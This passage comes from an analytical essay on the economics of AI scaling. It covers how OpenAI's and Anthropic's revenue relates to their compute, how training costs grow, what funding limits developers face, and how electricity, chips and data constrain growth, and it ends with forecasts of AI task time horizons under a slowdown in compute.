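| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10.5 billion |

Friar describes a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, better models bring in more customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. Friar adds that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster with more compute in those years.

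Ord doubted this when West brought it up in the discussion thread. If compute caused the revenue, the exponent must have stayed extremely close to 1 while the industry moved from pretraining to reasoning models. Ord could believe that of a mathematical or physical relationship, but revenue depends on rivals, prices and how many potential customers remain. Ord thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, or that the company set its prices to keep revenue in line with investment, and did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

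A simpler explanation is that much of a developer's capacity goes to answering customers, and serving three times as many customers takes about three times as many chips if each uses the same amount. A restaurant chain's revenue likewise grows with its number of tables, even if the food stays the same. Friar calls revenue a measure of the company's "ability to serve customers". An exponent of 1 between capacity and sales is therefore normal, and indicates little about how much more people will pay for a better model.

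Better methods make the relationship even harder to determine. If capacity and efficiency both triple, effective compute grows ninefold. If *ak* is 0.5, value then triples, because the square root of nine is three. OpenAI's three data points thus fit an exponent of 0.5 as well as they fit 1. One commenter in the thread predicted that nobody would see the chart again, because the correlation would not last.

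Another tripling would have taken OpenAI's annualized revenue to about $60 billion by the end of 2026. At the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months and about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The report attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Revenue has still grown about 2.5-fold in eleven months. Two flat months are too few to establish a new trend, but revenue evidently doesn't rise automatically with each new model.

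### Anthropic's growth and the price of being best

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute costs. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026), which takes its figures from the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the year to that quarter, revenue grew 14.7-fold while compute costs grew fourfold. The calculation used for OpenAI gives an exponent of about 1.9 for Anthropic, nearly twice OpenAI's. If compute determined revenue by a fixed law, two companies selling similar products over much the same period should not differ so much.

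A better explanation for Anthropic's growth is that many businesses began to find its products worth buying at about the same time. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 also rose about 12-fold, from over 950 to over 11,900. This fits the argument for thresholds, since Parekh credits the growth mainly to Anthropic's coding and office agents. However, such growth slows once most likely buyers have signed up, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

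The third quarter may already show some of that. Revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, while compute spending may have risen by about 80%. The 80% figure compares Epoch AI's figure of almost $10 billion for the third quarter with the second-quarter bill that Parekh's numbers imply, and the two sources may not count the same costs. A developer also buys compute for research whose products it will sell later, so a single quarter is weak evidence about the return.

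Anthropic's annualized revenue then picked up again, rising from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, by Ehsan's calculation. The figure is 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, so one busy month can inflate it. It is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. As Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, when a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 and counts the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion.

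The most direct evidence of convex value would be how much more customers pay for the best model than for the second best, but there is little public data on this. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This suggests that customers want the newest model, but they may just switch to it when it costs about the same as the old one. GPT-4.5 is a clearer test, and it failed at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

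Sales seem to respond to which company is ahead. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. In the autumn the positions reversed, and OpenAI's revenue stalled while Anthropic's rose by about 14% in a month. Rosen's theory predicts such shifts, in which a modest difference in quality moves billions of dollars. These shifts give each developer a strong reason to keep spending, but a customer who switches from one company to the other adds nothing to the combined revenue available to fund both.

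That total could still grow much larger as organisations learn to use what they already have. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reports that, after the World Economic Forum in January, Friar wrote of a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value organisations get from it. She said OpenAI's most advanced users consume seven times as much model output as the average user. If the rest catch up, revenue can rise for years without further gains in capability. This would help pay for existing models but weaken the case for training much larger ones, since better use of the old models would bring in money at far lower cost.

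## How long spending and compute can keep multiplying

At the present rate of scaling, the cost of the largest training run roughly triples each year, so developers' revenue or the money they raise from investors has to grow about as fast.

### The cost of the next training runs

Training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, while a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. Spending therefore has to grow by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 each year (4/1.4 to 5/1.4). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. The table starts from $500 million and gives later costs in billions of dollars. The 3.5-fold column uses Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training costs have been growing.

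| Years from now | Spending triples each year | Spending grows 3.5-fold | Chips stop improving and spending grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | 63 |
| 5 | 120 | 260 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 1,100 | 3,200 | 39,000 |

If spending triples each year, a training run would cost about $120 billion after five years. That is more than the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. After seven years, a run would cost over $1 trillion, a little under 1% of the roughly $120 trillion the world economy produces each year. By the twelfth year, it would cost more than the world economy's current annual output.

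Spending on training therefore can't triple every year for much more than a decade, but it can still grow a lot before then. An increase from $500 million to $1 trillion would multiply spending by 2,000 and, with seven years of chips getting cheaper, would buy about 21,000 times the compute. Frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so the industry could in principle repeat that increase and then double compute once more.

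These figures cover only the cost of using chips during the run. Buying and housing the whole cluster costs several times as much. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, written in 2024, extrapolated from a $500 million cluster for GPT-4 in 2022 to one costing more than $1 trillion around 2030.

### Whether investors will keep paying

OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, although revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion in shares that OpenAI paid its staff, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

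Adding OpenAI's loss to its revenue gives costs of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. Costs rose by 24%, half as fast as revenue. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year. That looks optimistic, since its annualized revenue was roughly flat in October and November.

Until then, investors have to cover the difference. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). At that price, selling 4% of the company would raise $50 billion, enough to cover more than a year of losses at the third-quarter rate. This depends on the valuation holding up, and investors became less willing to pay high prices for AI companies this autumn. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that an index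 of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If OpenAI's valuation fell by as much, it could still raise $50 billion, but it would have to sell 5.3% of the company.

A longer-term question is whether training runs pay for themselves. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. The typical frontier model lost half its share of market revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share it lost. Its revenue in dollars fell much less because the market was growing fast.

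In their analysis, a model repays its development cost if

*m* · *M* · *R* ≥ *C*

where *C* is the cost, *R* is the model's annualized revenue about a month after launch, and *m* is the share of revenue left after paying to run the model. *M* is the number of years of revenue at the rate *R* that the model brings in over its whole life. Zhang and colleagues put *M* at only 0.53 to 0.65 if the market grows about as fast as developers' revenue has. With *m* at 60%, a model's annualized revenue has to reach 2.6 to 3.1 times its cost within a month.

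A $500 million model therefore has to bring in $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion in revenue, which is easy for OpenAI or Anthropic today. A $120 billion model would have to bring in $310 billion to $370 billion, more than twice the two companies' latest combined annualized revenue. Revenue can keep up if it also triples each year. Over the past year, it nearly tripled at OpenAI and far more than tripled at Anthropic, but in the past two months OpenAI's revenue has grown too slowly to triple in a year.

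The condition is too strict in some ways. Developers build several models from one pretraining run and carry their data and methods over to the next, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this advantage loses only 40 to 50% of its value a year. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than large companies with long contracts. But the condition is too lenient in counting only the final training run, which leaves out the experiments that used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

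Slower progress would make training more profitable. Zhang and colleagues find that a model loses market share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. If every developer improved half as fast, each model would keep its customers for about twice as long and have more time to earn back its cost. Developers short of money might therefore wait longer between large training runs before any of them abandoned such runs, though the market would probably also grow more slowly if products improved less.

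### Electricity, construction and chips

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, reaching about 1.9 gigawatts. Five more years at that rate would bring it to about 460 gigawatts in 2030. Situational Awareness equates 100 gigawatts with more than 20% of American electricity production, so OpenAI alone would need over 90% of it. OpenAI's capacity therefore won't keep tripling every year through 2030, however much investors are willing to spend.

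Less extreme projections depend heavily on how efficient chips become. The essay's projection reaches 100 gigawatts for the largest cluster in 2030, but it assumes that each unit of computing needs about a kilowatt throughout. If the energy needed for the same computation fell 1.4-fold a year from 2022, the same cluster would need about 7 gigawatts. The evidence from recent chips is mixed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that better performance has generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the gains in ordinary processors at the height of Moore's law. But a chip that uses more power can still use less energy per operation if its speed rises faster than its power use.

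The price of electricity is unlikely to stop construction. At $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt cluster costs about $0.9 billion a year. If the cluster costs $30 billion and lasts five years, that adds $6 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would then raise the total by only 13%, so a developer can outbid most other customers or pay for its own generators. In a 2025 essay listed in Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and colleagues took a similar position, describing power in the subtitle as "less of a bottleneck than you think".

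Developers can't easily buy permission to build. On November 3, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites a count of 41 measures in ten states. A company turned away by one town can go to another, so these votes may do more to delay projects than to limit total construction. The delay could grow if whole states also reject data centres.

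Delays matter more when costs are tripling every year. A company that can build a cluster in a year must commit to three times its current spending before it sees how the next model sells. If the cluster takes three years, the company must commit to 27 times its current spending. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Ho, both of Epoch AI, argued that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute.

Chip factories impose a similar limit. By one estimate, the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs are growing fivefold. If the largest run now uses 5% of that stock, its share would rise by about half each year at these rates, and in a little over seven years it would need every AI chip in the world. Developers would have to slow down well before then, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

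### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

The trillion-dollar estimate assumes that chips will keep doing more computation per dollar. Dettmers thinks this improvement has already stopped because of how chips handle data. A chip has to move data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but they help less with moving data because, Dettmers argues, the resources required grow with the square of the distance. Chips keep small amounts of data close to the arithmetic circuits and larger amounts further away, where the distance makes access slower. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Engineers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic circuits, but most of them would sit idle waiting for data.

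By this account, performance per dollar peaked around 2018 for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. Later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and less precise numbers. Each cut in precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, lets a chip do more operations, but few bits are left to remove. Dettmers expects the remaining gains from arranging chips better in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

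Dettmers gives a broader reason that linear progress should need exponential resources in every field. Resources concentrated in one place interfere with each other, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less. The main example is experimental physics, where machines keep getting more expensive and results are inconclusive. This may be right as a general tendency, but it doesn't establish how much more each step will require. Chips also fit the rule, yet each doubling took so little extra research that the industry kept up the pace for half a century.

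The claim about hardware conflicts with Epoch AI's measurements, which show that AI chips are still improving in computation per dollar. The claim could still hold for the future if much of that gain came from features that can't be repeated. Epoch AI's older forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and attributed almost all progress to smaller transistors and more processing cores. Like Dettmers, it predicted that progress would stop, but later, between roughly 2027 and 2035, as transistors reached their physical limit.

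Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for the cloud company Together AI, replied a week after Dettmers's post. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply. Fu points out that training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover some of that unused capacity. Fu also argues that today's models do not yet reflect the latest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips had yet to show results.

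Using existing hardware more fully is a good answer to a forecast that scaling has one or two years left, but it doesn't remove the limit. Raising utilization from 20% to 60% would triple useful compute, enough for about eight months of growth at fivefold a year. Even perfect utilization would cover only one year. When a model runs at 5% of capacity, the possible gain is larger, up to a factor of 20, and could make AI services much cheaper, but a developer can make that gain only once too.

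A year later, the evidence on training compute favours Dettmers, and the evidence on model progress favours Fu. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, from July 2025. If the trend had continued, the record would now be about eight times higher. Developers disclose little about their newest models, however, so larger runs may have gone unreported. Models have kept improving rapidly, which makes it hard to argue that progress ends when cheap scaling does. Dettmers never doubted that existing AI is useful. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, both researchers urged people to use AI agents, and Dettmers warned that those who don't will be left behind.

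### Training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, fivefold yearly growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much data each year, or 56 times as much after five years. People write new text far more slowly than that.

*Will scaling work* is a dialogue between an imagined believer and an imagined sceptic. The sceptic argues that the available data falls short of what is needed by a factor of 100,000, and that using text several times, adding images and video, and learning more from each example would help, but not nearly enough. That shortfall applies to a very distant model. If a developer had already used all available text in a well-balanced run, training on 100,000 times as much would take 10 billion times the compute. At current growth, reaching that level would take 14 years, several years longer than developers could keep funding the growth.

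A smaller data shortage would still matter. If data stopped growing while model size and data were in balance, the Chinchilla formula implies that a larger model could reduce only the loss due to its limited size. At that point, this is 45% of reducible loss by the original fit and 51% by the re-estimate, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would leave about half the reducible loss. This limit applies only to predicting text with a fixed supply of it.

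Developers can partly get around a shortage of data by using machine-generated text and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check, but developers can write more of these, at least in mathematics and programming. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030, but equally plausible that progress will continue at its recent rate or speed up.

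### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, with *C* for training compute and *A* for efficiency:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

Efficiency improves by Jones's idea production function, with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run it therefore grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the growth rate of the time horizon is

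*g*_Y = *γ* · (1 + *λ*/*β*) · *g*_C

where *g*_C is the growth rate of total research compute and *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute alone grows by 1%. Slower growth in compute hurts twice, because developers have less for training and less for finding better methods. If *γ* and *λ*/*β* are constant, halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon. Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so half of fivefold yearly growth is growth by the square root of five, or 2.2-fold.

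The result depends on *γ* staying constant as models grow. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after adjusting for models with too little training data for their size. They estimated the slope at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

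The test is fairly weak. It covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The line also flattened somewhat among the largest models. When they allowed for that, the delays grew much longer, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to take place after the slowdown begins.

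The model treats experiments as the only input to better methods, so it assumes that AI can't speed up its own research enough to make up for scarce compute. Including human researchers as an input changes the result little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Including large numbers of AI researchers could change it much more if they can make progress with few experiments.

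Another objection is that forecasts based on inputs would have failed for chips in 1990. A forecaster who knew Jones's formula and the chip industry's exact numbers, but assumed that the industry could no longer increase its research effort, would have predicted about 7 doublings of the transistor count by 2014. There were about 12, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 30. The formula would have been right, but the growing chip market paid for more research. Whitfill and colleagues face the same risk, because a company's spending plans for 2030 depend on what its models earn before then.

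So far, horizons have grown faster than in either of their scenarios. At their old trend of doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour working week around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in November 2026. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027.

Compute alone doesn't explain the acceleration. In the data up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. After accounting for cheaper chips, Epoch AI's figures for compute spending suggest that compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, including what they use to serve customers, now grows about 4.5- to 6-fold a year, while the time horizon grows about tenfold. Either *γ* has risen, or methods have improved faster than the model allows, perhaps because of reinforcement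 learning, better data or help from AI.

This makes the forecast's dates doubtful, but a slowdown in compute could still matter a great deal. If halving the exponential growth rate of compute still halved that of horizons, horizons that had been growing tenfold a year would grow 3.2-fold instead. They would then double about every seven months, the same pace that people found remarkable in 2025.

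The logarithmic formula gives a similar result for benchmark scores. Suppose training budgets level off and compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year. If efficiency still triples every year regardless of compute, scores rise 56% as fast as they did when compute grew fivefold a year. If efficiency depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, scores rise only a quarter as fast. The formula has no ceiling in either case. Each tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points as the last one, but takes nearly six years instead of 17 months.
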